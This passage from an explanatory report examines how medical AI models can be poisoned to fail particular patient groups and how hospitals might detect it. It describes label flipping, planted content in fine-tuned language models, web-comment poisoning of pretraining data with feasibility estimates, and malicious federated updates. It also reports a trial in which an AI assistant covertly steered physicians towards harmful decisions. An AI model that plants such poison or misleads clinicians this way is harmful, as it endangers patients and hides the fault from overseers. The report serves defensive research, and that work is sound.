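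These figures are attack success rates after filtering. Afane and colleagues do not report the filter's detection rate (the share of poisoned records it caught) or its false-alarm rate (the share of clean records it discarded). SCOUT flags a fixed percentage of words whether or not the data are poisoned, so false alarms are certain on a clean dataset.

All the targets were trigger words, and none was a demographic group. SCOUT might detect an attack on women if the poison made the word "woman" unusually influential, but removing the records that contain the word could then do more harm. Suppose 5,000 records are labeled "no heart disease", 2,000 of them contain the word "woman", and 100 of those are poisoned. If SCOUT flags the word, it will remove all 2,000 records, including 1,900 correct ones. The women left in the training data would nearly all have heart disease, and the final model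 might overdiagnose it in women. For this kind of attack, checking the records that contain the flagged word would be safer than deleting them.

### Comparing a tuned model with its base model

A hospital that buys a fine-tuned language model may never see the training data. If it can use the base model, the version before fine-tuning, it can compare the two models' answers instead. *Localize-and-Detect*, published in October 2026, tests this method on models that the PoisonForge attack has poisoned to insert particular content when they perform one kind of task. The hospital doesn't need to know the task or the content in advance, but it needs a list of tasks to check.

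Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks. In the first stage, both models receive the same prompts, and the software compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next word or part of a word. It measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{tuned}} + p_{\text{base}})$$

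where $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is zero when the two models agree. The software averages it over each task's prompts and keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. In the second stage, it collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for words or phrases that never appear in the base model's answers. It reports poisoning if one of them appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers.

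The researchers tested the method on 216 poisoned models, each trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the three selected | 73 | 81 |
| Poisoning detected and task correctly named | 56 (52%) | 61 (56%) |

The method gave a correct report for 54% of the poisoned models and did better when the attack was strong. It was correct for 45 of the 53 Llama models (85%) that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers to the poisoned task, but for only 11 of the 55 Llama models (20%) with weaker attacks.

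The method wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, or 3.3%, although with so few models the true rate could be as high as 17%. If one model in 100 were poisoned, a 54% detection rate and a 3.3% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one alarm in seven was real. But the method also shows which phrase caused the alarm. For the wrongly flagged model, the phrase was "make sure", which a person could easily dismiss.

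Without the base model's answers as a reference, the second stage wrongly flagged 28 of the 30 clean models. But a large difference between a model's answers and the base model's does not prove poisoning, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's answers. Access to the models' internal activations did not improve the method.

The method mostly fails if the poisoned task is missing from the list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the software classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks doesn't solve this, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Rewording the prompts also reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34, partly because it weakened the attacks.

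#### What the comparison could do for patient groups

None of the 216 models had a demographic or medical target, but the first stage transferred to other kinds of target. In a separate attack on particular concepts, such as physics, the first stage ranked the targeted concept among the top three of 33 for seven of eight models. The method could plausibly rank patient groups if a tester replaced the list of tasks with a list of groups.

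The tester would have to do this deliberately, because averaging over all the prompts for a task dilutes a change that affects only one group. A better test would be to ask both models the same medical questions about patients from different groups and check whether fine-tuning had changed the answers more for one group. The base model's answers would provide a baseline for each group, including any bias the model already had, so the tester could see what fine-tuning had added. But legitimate medical training should also change some answers more for one group, for instance by teaching the model about pregnancy.

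The second stage is less suitable because it needs repeated wording. It might catch planted refusals if they always began with the same phrase. However, the poisoned ChatDoctor model in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment refused only 23% of questions from South Asian patients, well below the 60% threshold. Vague advice or a preference for a weaker treatment might produce no repeated phrase, so someone would have to judge the content of the answers to detect that kind of harm.

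The comparison also assumes that the base model is clean. A hospital that compared the finished ChatDoctor model with the version just before its medical training would be comparing two poisoned models, and both might refuse the same patients. For image classifiers, a base network pretrained on everyday photographs can't diagnose pneumonia, so it has no medical answers to compare. The hospital would need an earlier diagnostic version or an independently trained model.

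## The case for tracing where the data came from

Comparing a suspect model or its training data with a clean earlier version works only if someone has kept that version and can show that nobody has altered it since. A provenance record is a verifiable account of where each piece of data came from, who changed it and when. Checking this record can stop some attacks before training, and investigators can use it as a starting point for the others.

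One reason to trace where data came from is that screening its content has limits. In the case Jagielski and colleagues' theorem describes, a group has as many false records as true ones, and no filter can tell them apart by their content. But if ten of those records came from several radiologists over three years, and the other ten came from one account on one afternoon, an investigator has evidence that isn't in the images or the labels.

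Old versions of a dataset also help measure target damage, which requires a clean model for comparison. A developer who kept the data from before a suspicious change can train a second model on it with the same procedure, then test both models on the same patients. A hospital that bought only the finished model has to rely on the developer to do this.

### How the records work

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single label gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can practically make a second file with the same hash. If a developer hashes a dataset and gets the value the hospital published, the file is almost certainly unchanged.

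An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored next to it. To guard against this, the hospital can sign the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can sign a new hash.

A version history preserves each state of the dataset, and a label log lists every change: the record, the old and new labels, the account or software that made the change, the time and the reason. Software can chain the log's entries together so that nobody can quietly edit them later. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ the hash function, each entry gets the hash

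$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $\|$ means joining the two pieces of text. Changing an old entry changes its hash and all the later ones. If a partner hospital keeps a copy of yesterday's last hash, even the log's administrator can't rewrite yesterday's entries without being found out.

Dataset documentation records details that a log leaves out, such as which hospitals and scanners supplied the images, how the developer chose the patients, what rules the labellers followed and how many patients belong to each demographic group. People write it by hand, so it can be wrong or incomplete.

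The record should also cover pretrained models and adapters, since poison can enter through them, as it did in Al Mamun and colleagues' experiment.

For a retrieval system, the hospital can accept documents only from approved publishers, check their signatures and have a named person approve each new version. These steps block an attacker who can only add pages to a public site. They don't protect against a poisoned encoder downloaded from a trusted publisher, because a signature shows who published a file, not whether it is safe.

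### One altered label

In an invented example, a radiologist correctly labels a nine-year-old's chest X-ray as pneumonia on 3 March. The hospital signs the dataset on 10 March, and a developer downloads it on 15 March to train a model. The table shows three ways the label could end up as "no finding".

| Source of the false label | When | What the record contains | What the checks find on 15 March |
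|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who has broken into the file server | 12 March | The signed hash of the original file | The hash doesn't match, so the developer stops |
| An analyst with permission to edit labels | 5 March | The analyst's account, the time, and both labels | Nothing, because the signature is valid |
| Labelling software used instead of the radiologist | 3 March | The software's name and version | Nothing, because the signature is valid |

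The developer catches the outsider before training starts. If the hospital has hashed each record separately, the developer can also see which record changed and restore it from a signed copy. This check needs no demographic data or clean reference set, and it can detect a change to a single label, whereas a subgroup audit may need dozens of patients with the disease to detect a large drop in performance. But the check only detects changes made after signing. If an outsider steals the analyst's password and edits the label on 5 March, the edit will appear to be the analyst's.

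Suppose an analyst changes some labels, the model trains on them, and an audit later finds that it misses too much pneumonia in children. An investigator can search the log of label changes for children's labels that someone changed from "pneumonia" to "no finding". If staff normally reverse 3% of pneumonia labels on a second look, an analyst who reviewed 100 such cases should have reversed about three. Forty reversals would stand out, but six would not, because an honest analyst has about an 8% chance of reversing six or more.

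The hospital could run this search every week instead of waiting for an audit, and might then catch a crude attack before training. But someone would first have to decide to sort the changes by age, so the problem of choosing the right group remains. The log also doesn't establish why someone made the changes, since an analyst with 40 reversals may have been correcting a careless colleague.

The labelling software is harder to investigate, since nobody changed its labels and there may be no other labeller to compare it with. Radiologists would have to reread a sample of the images it labelled from each group. If they found a bias against children, investigators could use the record to find the other images and datasets that the same version had labelled.

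### Text that was false from the start

Language models learn mostly from web pages, whose authors the developer doesn't know. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July 2026, estimates how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a model's training data. The researchers did not post anything on live sites. They inserted poisoned comments into stored copies of web pages, then ran the pages through a public data-cleaning process. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

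$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The first is the share of 181,857 pages that had comments, the second is the chance that a comment survives text extraction, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters for form, language and quality. At 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. The filters did little to single out the poison, since they passed 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of those with ordinary comments.

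A provenance record for one of these pages would list its address, the date of collection and a hash of the text. These details would all be correct, but they wouldn't show that the comment was false. The record could even make the comment look more reliable. Current cleaning methods mostly treat a page as a single document, so if the page belonged to a respected medical charity, the charity would appear to be the source of a stranger's comment.

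The study proposes handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing older and newer copies of a page to find added comments. It did not test these measures. Because they are based on where text came from, they would also discount honest posts, such as patients' accounts of rare side effects.

Developers themselves can lose track of the source when they use a language model to rewrite web text before training. About two-thirds of the planted false claims survived such rewriting. If the provenance record lists only the rewriting model as the source, an investigator can't trace a false claim back to the original web page. Such a record would also make it hard to trace harmless-looking synthetic text that carries a bias.

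The poison had a much weaker effect on finished models than during pretraining. The researchers planted preferences between rival companies, including two vaccine makers, rather than a bias against a demographic group. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After further training on clean instructions and conversations, the preference was 54.0%, compared with 51.3% in a clean model. This is reassuring about a simple planted preference in a small model, but it doesn't show how well a bias against one group of patients would survive further training.

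### Training across hospitals that keep their records private

Federated learning, in which hospitals share changes to a model but not their records, makes tracing harder. Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*, describe the general approach as bringing the code to the data. Each hospital $k$ returns its change in the parameters, $\Delta_k$, and a central server updates the shared model:

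$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_k \omega_k \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\omega_k$ for the weight given to hospital $k$, which usually depends on how many records the hospital has. The server can log which hospital sent each update, but the label logs stay at the hospitals with the records, so nobody at the centre can trace a suspicious update back to an altered label.

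A poisoning attack may not alter any labels. Casaletto and colleagues distinguish poisoning through false data from poisoning through changes to the analysis itself. In *EAB-FL*, Meerza and Liu (2024) tested an attack of the second kind, in which malicious participants alter only the updates they send and leave their records untouched, so checking every record at those sites would reveal nothing wrong.

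The table gives their results for standard federated learning. The gap is the difference between two demographic groups in the share of actual positives the model finds, which in a diagnostic model would be the difference in sensitivity. Each participant had a 10% chance of being malicious in the first test and a 20% chance in the other two.

| Data and groups | Gap, clean / attacked | Accuracy, clean / attacked |
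|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, by sex | 0.23 / 0.41 | 91% / 88% |
| Income records, by race | 0.25 / 0.41 | 83% / 80% |
| Face photographs, by race | 0.24 / 0.38 | 87% / 84% |

Meerza and Liu also tried four defences that screen or limit unusual updates. Two that look for dissimilar updates failed to detect the attack. A third rejected some malicious updates, but the gap mostly stayed above 0.3. Training methods designed to make models fairer lowered the gap, but even with the method that worked best on the celebrity photographs, the attack raised the gap from 0.15 to 0.31. None of these tests used medical data. The three-point loss of accuracy might also attract attention if the network had a clean model for comparison.

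An attacker may need to control only one participant. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) used one malicious participant among 3, 10 or 30 to produce a large difference in accuracy between subgroups. The attack worked best with three participants, when each had more data.

Stricter screening can exclude the wrong hospital. Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *FairMean* that the shared model may have a high loss at a poisoned site because the labels are false, and at an honest site because its patients are unusual. A children's hospital in a network of adult hospitals could have a high loss for the second reason. In one of their tests on everyday photographs, two of ten participants had false labels. Adding a filter that trims extreme updates to an existing fairness method cut accuracy at the worst-served honest participant from 46% to under 1%. Their own method, which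 keeps every update and gives participants with a high loss extra weight up to a fixed limit, achieved 52% on the same measure. These figures concern fairness between participants, not between demographic groups.

#### A defence with a guarantee

Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, also keep every participant but give less weight to those with more biased models. Each participant reports a score $F_k$ from 0 to 1, which is the gap between two groups in the share of positives found. The server then sets the weights

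$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is a number slightly above 1. It also limits the size of every update to $C$, so a participant can move the shared model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round.

The paper gives computer-checked proofs that a participant's weight falls whenever its score rises and the other scores stay the same. It also proves that no weight reaches zero. The second result matters for a hospital that treats many patients from a minority group, because excluding the hospital would remove those patients from training.

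Much depends on the other participants. In an invented example, three hospitals train a model with $\eta = 1.01$, and the attacker's true gap is 0.5. Equal weighting would give each hospital a weight of 0.33.

| Gaps at the two honest hospitals | Gap the attacker reports | Attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 (false) | 0.36 |

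Trivedi and colleagues' experiments on credit and income records show the first two patterns. On Taiwanese credit data, one attack changed the accuracy of the attacker's model by less than a percentage point, so an accuracy check would probably have missed it. The method still cut the attacker's weight from 0.333 to 0.198. On income data, the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker received slightly more than an equal share of the weight at three of four attack strengths. At the highest strength, the attacker's weight fell to 0.183, but the accuracy of its model was then 20 points away from that of an unattacked model, so a simpler check would have caught the attack.

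Giving the attacker less weight did not reliably make results fairer for the other participants. On the Taiwanese data, the gap at the honest participants stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 with every method tested. Trivedi and colleagues did not test FairTrade, a rival method, and they call a direct comparison with it the most important experiment missing from their paper. They report that in tests from *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025), one malicious participant produced a disparity of 0.442 under an older defence but only 0.049 under FairTrade.

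The guarantee assumes that participants report their scores honestly, so it does not cover the case in the last row of the table. Trivedi and colleagues note that authenticating a score shows who sent it, but not whether the sender calculated it correctly. Similarly, a signature on a dataset does not show that the data are correct.

Local scores can also miss a gap in the whole population, even when hospitals report them honestly. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases in both men and women at hospital A, but only 10% in both at hospital B. Each hospital reports no gap between men and women. If A has 90 men and 10 women with the disease, and B has 10 men and 90 women with it, the model detects 82 of the 100 men but only 18 of the 100 women.

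The score also shares a weakness with audits that look only for gaps. An attack on a group that the clean model served better would at first lower the score, so the server would give the attacker more weight.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules on these questions. The systems it classes as high-risk include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to account for collection methods and "the origin of data" when they manage training, validation and test data. The technical documentation must describe the data's provenance and the labelling procedures. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against data poisoning (Article 15) and tell users how the system performs for specific groups of people (Article 13).

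These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and changed several related rules.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force and lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties it will limit where product law already gives equivalent protection |
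| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for a list of sensitive uses, including emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older systems |

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, but kept medical devices. The Commission may limit some duties, including those on data governance and cybersecurity, so the final requirements for medical devices could still change.

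The Act exempts systems already on the market before its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. Developers can keep selling new units of an exempt model. A device that went on sale in 2027 with poisoned training data could remain in private clinics for years without its developer having to meet the Act's rules on data origin.

The permission to use sensitive data could make subgroup audits easier, but it doesn't require hospitals to carry them out. The law also requires hospitals to delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hospital that corrected a bias and deleted its ethnicity data might later lack the baseline it needs to recognise an attack.

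EU medical-device law, which has applied since May 2021, requires software makers to manage risks and information security, but it has no specific rules on training data.

Since March 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a list of software components and a plan for handling security flaws. The list can show which code library a device uses, but not who labelled an X-ray. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA described data poisoning as a threat and recommended that developers explain how they collected and labelled their data and report performance for relevant patient groups, though its guidance is not binding.

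A separate federal rule from 2024 covers hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funds. They had until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. An X-ray model that infers a child's age from the image has no such input, so a hospital could leave it out of that search.

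## Whether a hospital would recognise the harm as an attack

A hospital that audits its model can find that the model misses more disease in one group of patients than in another, but the audit won't show why. Models that nobody has attacked also show large gaps, so the hospital would have little reason to suspect sabotage. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect an attack to pass as ordinary bias for months or years, while others think a hospital should respond to a dangerous gap before it knows the cause.

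### Large gaps in models that nobody attacked

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on a total of 707,626 X-rays from MIMIC, CheXpert and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. They measured how often a model reported "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. On MIMIC, the models made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The error rate was often even higher for patients in two of these groups.

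The same groups received fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models were specifically underdiagnosing these patients, since a model that was simply less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. But label flipping produces the same pattern, as in the invented test on 100 children. A hospital therefore can't use the pattern to tell an attack from ordinary bias.

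A hospital also cannot look up which groups a clean model would be expected to serve badly. On the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates of missed disease. The test set contained few patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying. Either fact could explain this result.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their accompanying reports without disease labels. Among women in MIMIC, its false negative rate (the share of sick patients it called healthy) was about 20 percentage points higher for those aged 18 to 40 than for those over 80. When Kulkarni and colleagues flipped 75% of young patients' pneumonia labels, the false negative rate for that group was only 5 points above the overall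 rate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the difference between two extreme groups and the second compares a group with an average, but a gap that arises without an attack can easily be as large as one caused by poisoning.

The gaps were wider for some findings. On a Spanish collection, the researchers checked 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. For 45 of them, the rate of missed cases differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. For 31, it differed by more than 5 points between women and men. The gap between women and men reached 24 points for multiple nodules, though only 102 images showed that finding.

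When three radiologists read 666 of the CheXpert images, their performance varied less between patient groups than the model's did. This suggests that the model's gaps aren't only due to disease being harder to see in some patients. But the 666 images include few patients from groups such as Black women, so it's uncertain how much smaller the radiologists' gaps are.

### How ordinary causes produce a gap

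In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, a reply to the 2021 study, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study's gaps could have several causes and that its experiment could not separate them. One possible cause is that disease is more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that has learned these rates needs less evidence to classify a younger woman as healthy.

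A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the evidence in the images follows two equally wide bell curves, one for sick patients and one for healthy ones, and separates them equally well in both age groups, with an AUROC of 0.85. The averages of the curves are then $d \approx 1.47$ standard deviations apart. If the hospital uses one threshold for everyone, the evidence the model needs to call a younger woman healthy is lower by

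$$\frac{1}{d}\,\ln\frac{0.21/0.79}{0.09/0.91} \approx 0.67$$

standard deviations. A threshold that misses 10% of the sick women over 40 would miss 27% of those under 40. That is a gap of 17 points, even though every label is correct.

Bernhardt and colleagues say developers can correct this kind of gap, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, that combining traits quickly increases the number of thresholds, and that reducing missed cases may cause many more false alarms.

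False labels are a different problem, because the same signs in an image are labelled one way in one group and another way elsewhere. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the data may be the only effective remedy. An attacker can cause this fault deliberately by flipping labels, but doctors who underdiagnose a group can also cause it, as can labelling software. Programs that read radiologists' reports produced most of the labels in these collections, and for "no finding" in CheXpert, the program's F1 score against radiologists was only 0.76. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that nobody had checked how well such programs work for different groups.

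Flipping a random share of a group's positive labels lowers the group's scores without changing their order, so a new threshold could close the resulting gap. A hospital therefore can't rule out false labels just because a new threshold closes the gap.

Checking the scores against clean labels would be more informative. If a difference in disease rates explains the gap, about 40% of the young women the model scores at 40% risk should be ill. If someone flipped half of the group's positive labels and the model learned the altered labels perfectly, the figure would be about 80%. This check can't distinguish an attacker from a careless labeller, and scores can also be wrong because the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data.

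Equipment and location can also affect a model's performance. *CheXclusion* (2020) notes that the MIMIC images came from an emergency department, while the NIH hospital treats more complicated cases. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia partly by recognising where the X-ray was taken. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that this kind of bias can persist in large, carefully curated collections. If a children's ward replaced its scanner, the model could suddenly become worse for children while adults' results stayed the same.

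A vendor can also harm a group by leaving it out of the training data. Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* that models trained only on adults transfer poorly to children. A hospital that found its model missing pneumonia in children would reasonably consider this explanation long before sabotage.

### Evidence that would point to an attack

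Some findings are easier to explain by an attack than by ordinary bias, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Finding | Innocent explanation | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The gap appears suddenly with a new model version | The scanner, threshold or mix of patients changed at the same time | Run both versions on the same stored images, using comparable thresholds |
| False labels for the group come mainly from one source | That source is careless, or follows different labelling rules | See whether it makes the same mistakes for other groups |
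| The gap disappears after retraining without that source | The source supplied unusual patients | Remove similar records from other sources instead, and retrain |

The retraining test is the strongest of these, but only with a proper comparison. Suppose a model misses 12 percentage points more pneumonia in children than in adults, and the gap falls to 3 points when the developer leaves out one clinic's records. Any change to the training data can shift the results, as can random choices during training. The developer should train several models without the clinic's records and several without an equal number of children's records from elsewhere. If the gap stays near 12 points in the second set, the clinic's records are probably responsible.

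This would identify a source but not a motive. A careless labeller tends to make mistakes in both directions and for many kinds of patient. Errors look more deliberate if they all change "pneumonia" to "no finding" and affect only children. But a doctor who believes that pneumonia is rare in children could make the same errors. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence about the person's conduct, such as edits made through a colleague's account or after the review had closed.

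Attacks are presumably much rarer than ordinary bias, so the evidence has to be strong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{finding} \mid \text{attack}]}{\Pr[\text{finding} \mid \text{no attack}]}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one gap in 1,000 results from an attack and that a finding is 20 times as likely after an attack as without one. That finding raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only 2%. A second, equally strong finding raises it to 29%, and a third to 89%. This calculation assumes the findings are independent. A careless clinic could cause both a cluster of false labels and a gap that disappears on retraining, so those two findings together are only slightly stronger evidence of an attack than one alone.

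Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing several vendors' models, which could add independent evidence. If models of different designs agree with each other but not with their own older versions, the researchers think medical practice has probably changed, whereas a single model that differs from the rest is suspect. The hospital would first have to measure how much the models normally disagree, since even expert radiologists disagree about 3% to 5% of cases.

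Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues give some support to this idea. They think the gaps they measured come mostly from the data and would appear whatever algorithm a developer used, so models trained on similar patients should often share ordinary biases. But their NIH models failed different groups than their MIMIC and CheXpert models did, so a model can also stand out even if nobody has attacked it.

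### Acting before anyone knows the cause

A missed pneumonia harms the patient equally whether an attacker or an old scanner caused the error. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, argue that a hospital should begin a safety review without waiting to establish the cause. They recommend deciding in advance what will trigger a review, such as a serious incident, a group's results falling below a set limit, or a cluster of similar errors or complaints. A named committee should then have authority to add safeguards or to restrict, suspend or retire the model.

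They also want each update tested separately for its effect on different groups, with conditions set in advance for returning to the previous version. This would limit the harm from a poisoned update even if nobody suspected poisoning. Their article is a proposal and does not test whether hospitals that follow it catch problems sooner.

Suspending a model for everyone could also harm patients outside the affected group if the model catches disease that busy radiologists overlook. A hospital could instead keep using it for other patients and have a radiologist read every X-ray from the affected group without relying on it.

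Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the cause matters because it determines the repair, and poisoning strengthens this argument. If the hospital decides that the model had too few examples of children, the obvious remedy is to collect more, but this adds more poison if the examples come from the clinic that supplied the false labels. Adjusting the threshold could hide the damage until the next round of training, when further false labels might shift the scores again.

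The cause also matters to other hospitals. A badly adjusted threshold is a local problem, but a poisoned vendor model could affect every customer. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that, in one scenario, a single poisoned medical model could reach 50 to 200 institutions. If a hospital returned to an older version without telling anyone, it would protect its own patients, but patients at the other institutions would still be at risk.

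These arguments support restricting the model first and investigating afterwards. The hospital should save the suspect version, its settings and the affected cases before installing a replacement, so that investigators can still run the tests described above. It should also tell the vendor and other users about the gap immediately, even without proof of an attack.

### How long an attack might pass as ordinary bias

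Abtahi and colleagues give the most pessimistic account of whether a hospital would recognise an attack. In their opening scenario, an attacker poisons the lung-cancer model with about 250 images, and researchers discover the attack only years later, when they review patients' outcomes.

The paper reviews 41 security studies, applies their results to eight hypothetical scenarios and uses expert judgement to estimate how long detection would take. It includes no trial of this attack and no study of a hospital where it had happened.

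| Hypothetical target | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector that fails certain groups | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that gives biased drug advice | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Pathology model trained across several hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium |
| Model sold by a vendor to many hospitals | More than 1 year | Medium |
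| Emergency triage during a crisis | More than 1 year | Low |
| Organ allocation | 3–5 years | Low |

The estimates are not entirely consistent. The pneumonia attack closely resembles the opening scenario, yet the estimated detection time is 6 to 12 months for one and years for the other. The organ-allocation estimate is less useful than the reasoning behind it, which is that the United States performs only about 40,000 transplants a year and the effect of a poor match on survival may take years to appear.

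Harmful disparities in medicine can go uncorrected for a long time. Abtahi and colleagues recount that doctors used a formula for kidney function that included the patient's race, and that for decades it delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation. The practice ended only in 2022. It was not an attack, but an attacker's false labels would be harder to find than the formula's use of race, which was no secret.

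### Whether doctors would notice

Doctors see the model's answers alongside the patient, so they might catch errors that a test set misses. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions about anonymised neurological intensive-care cases with help from an AI assistant. All of them used the same model under two sets of instructions, without being told. The assistant steered them towards the correct options under one set and towards harmful options under the other.

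| | Helpful assistant | Misleading assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

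The trial is strong evidence that doctors can follow bad advice without recognising it as deliberate, but it bears only indirectly on group-targeted poisoning. The researchers changed the assistant's instructions rather than poisoning its training data. The assistant could also give arguments for the harmful option during the conversation, whereas an X-ray classifier gives a score and a chatbot poisoned to be vague may not give arguments for any option. The harm also wasn't confined to one group of patients.

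These differences could make the harm either easier or harder to notice in a hospital than in the experiment. An assistant that actively persuades may mislead doctors more than a faulty score does, and doctors outside an experiment can ask colleagues and may later learn what happened to their patients. But the misleading assistant steered physicians wrong repeatedly, which should have made it easier to notice than a model that fails one group. A doctor who sees two affected patients a month, among hundreds of others, has little chance of spotting a pattern.

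An earlier trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, came closer to testing a fault linked to a demographic trait. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. Its explanations highlighted bones instead of the lungs, and some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Their accuracy without AI was 73%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The explanations gave clinicians a visible clue in each case that the model was using the wrong part of the image, but a poisoned model might not provide one.

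False advice can change how doctors interpret treatment results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly sorted patients into those who were more and less sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave more doses to the supposedly sensitive patients and then judged the drug more effective for them. If a poisoned model told doctors that a treatment works less well in one group, doctors might likewise prescribe it less to that group and so see fewer recoveries that could show the model was wrong.

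This is a problem for Abtahi and colleagues' proposal that clinicians review the cases on which several models disagree. Reviewers would do better to judge each case before seeing any model's answer, and someone else would have to compare the results by group.

### How long monitoring would take

The MIMIC collection gives a rough idea of how many patients one hospital could monitor. It contains X-rays of 65,079 patients from 2011 to 2016, or about 10,800 patients a year. The table assumes that 10% of each group has pneumonia, that the hospital knows its model used to detect 90% of those cases, and that each group's share of the patients equals its share of the images. It uses the audit calculations for a single group with a known baseline, which require 86 sick patients to detect a fall to 80% and 24 to detect a fall to 70%.

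| Group | Share of images | Sick patients a year | Time to detect a fall to 80% | Time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged up to 20 | 2.2% | 24 | 3.6 years | 1 year |
| Hispanic | 6.4% | 70 | 15 months | 4 months |
| Black | 18.6% | 202 | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| Female | 47.8% | 519 | 2 months | 2–3 weeks |

By this calculation, a hospital that checks these groups would detect an attack on women sooner than the 6 to 12 months estimated for the poisoned pneumonia detector, but would take longer than that to detect a moderate attack on the youngest patients. If the hospital checks 17 separate groups, it needs 151 sick patients from a group, rather than 86, to detect a fall to 80%. Seeing that many among the youngest patients would take more than six years.

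The times also hold only if the hospital finds out who was really ill. It will learn about a missed case only if the patient returns, has another test or has the X-ray read again. If it confirms the diagnosis in half of the sick patients, chosen without regard to the model's answer, the times double. If it mainly follows up patients the model flagged, it will overlook the missed cases and overestimate the model's sensitivity.

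Frequent updates also make harm harder to detect. A hospital that replaces its model every year would see only about 24 sick patients aged up to 20 with each version, enough to detect a fall of 20 percentage points but not one of 10. Testing old and new versions on the same stored images avoids the wait for new patients, but it can't reveal problems that begin after installation.

#### What hospitals gain by pooling results

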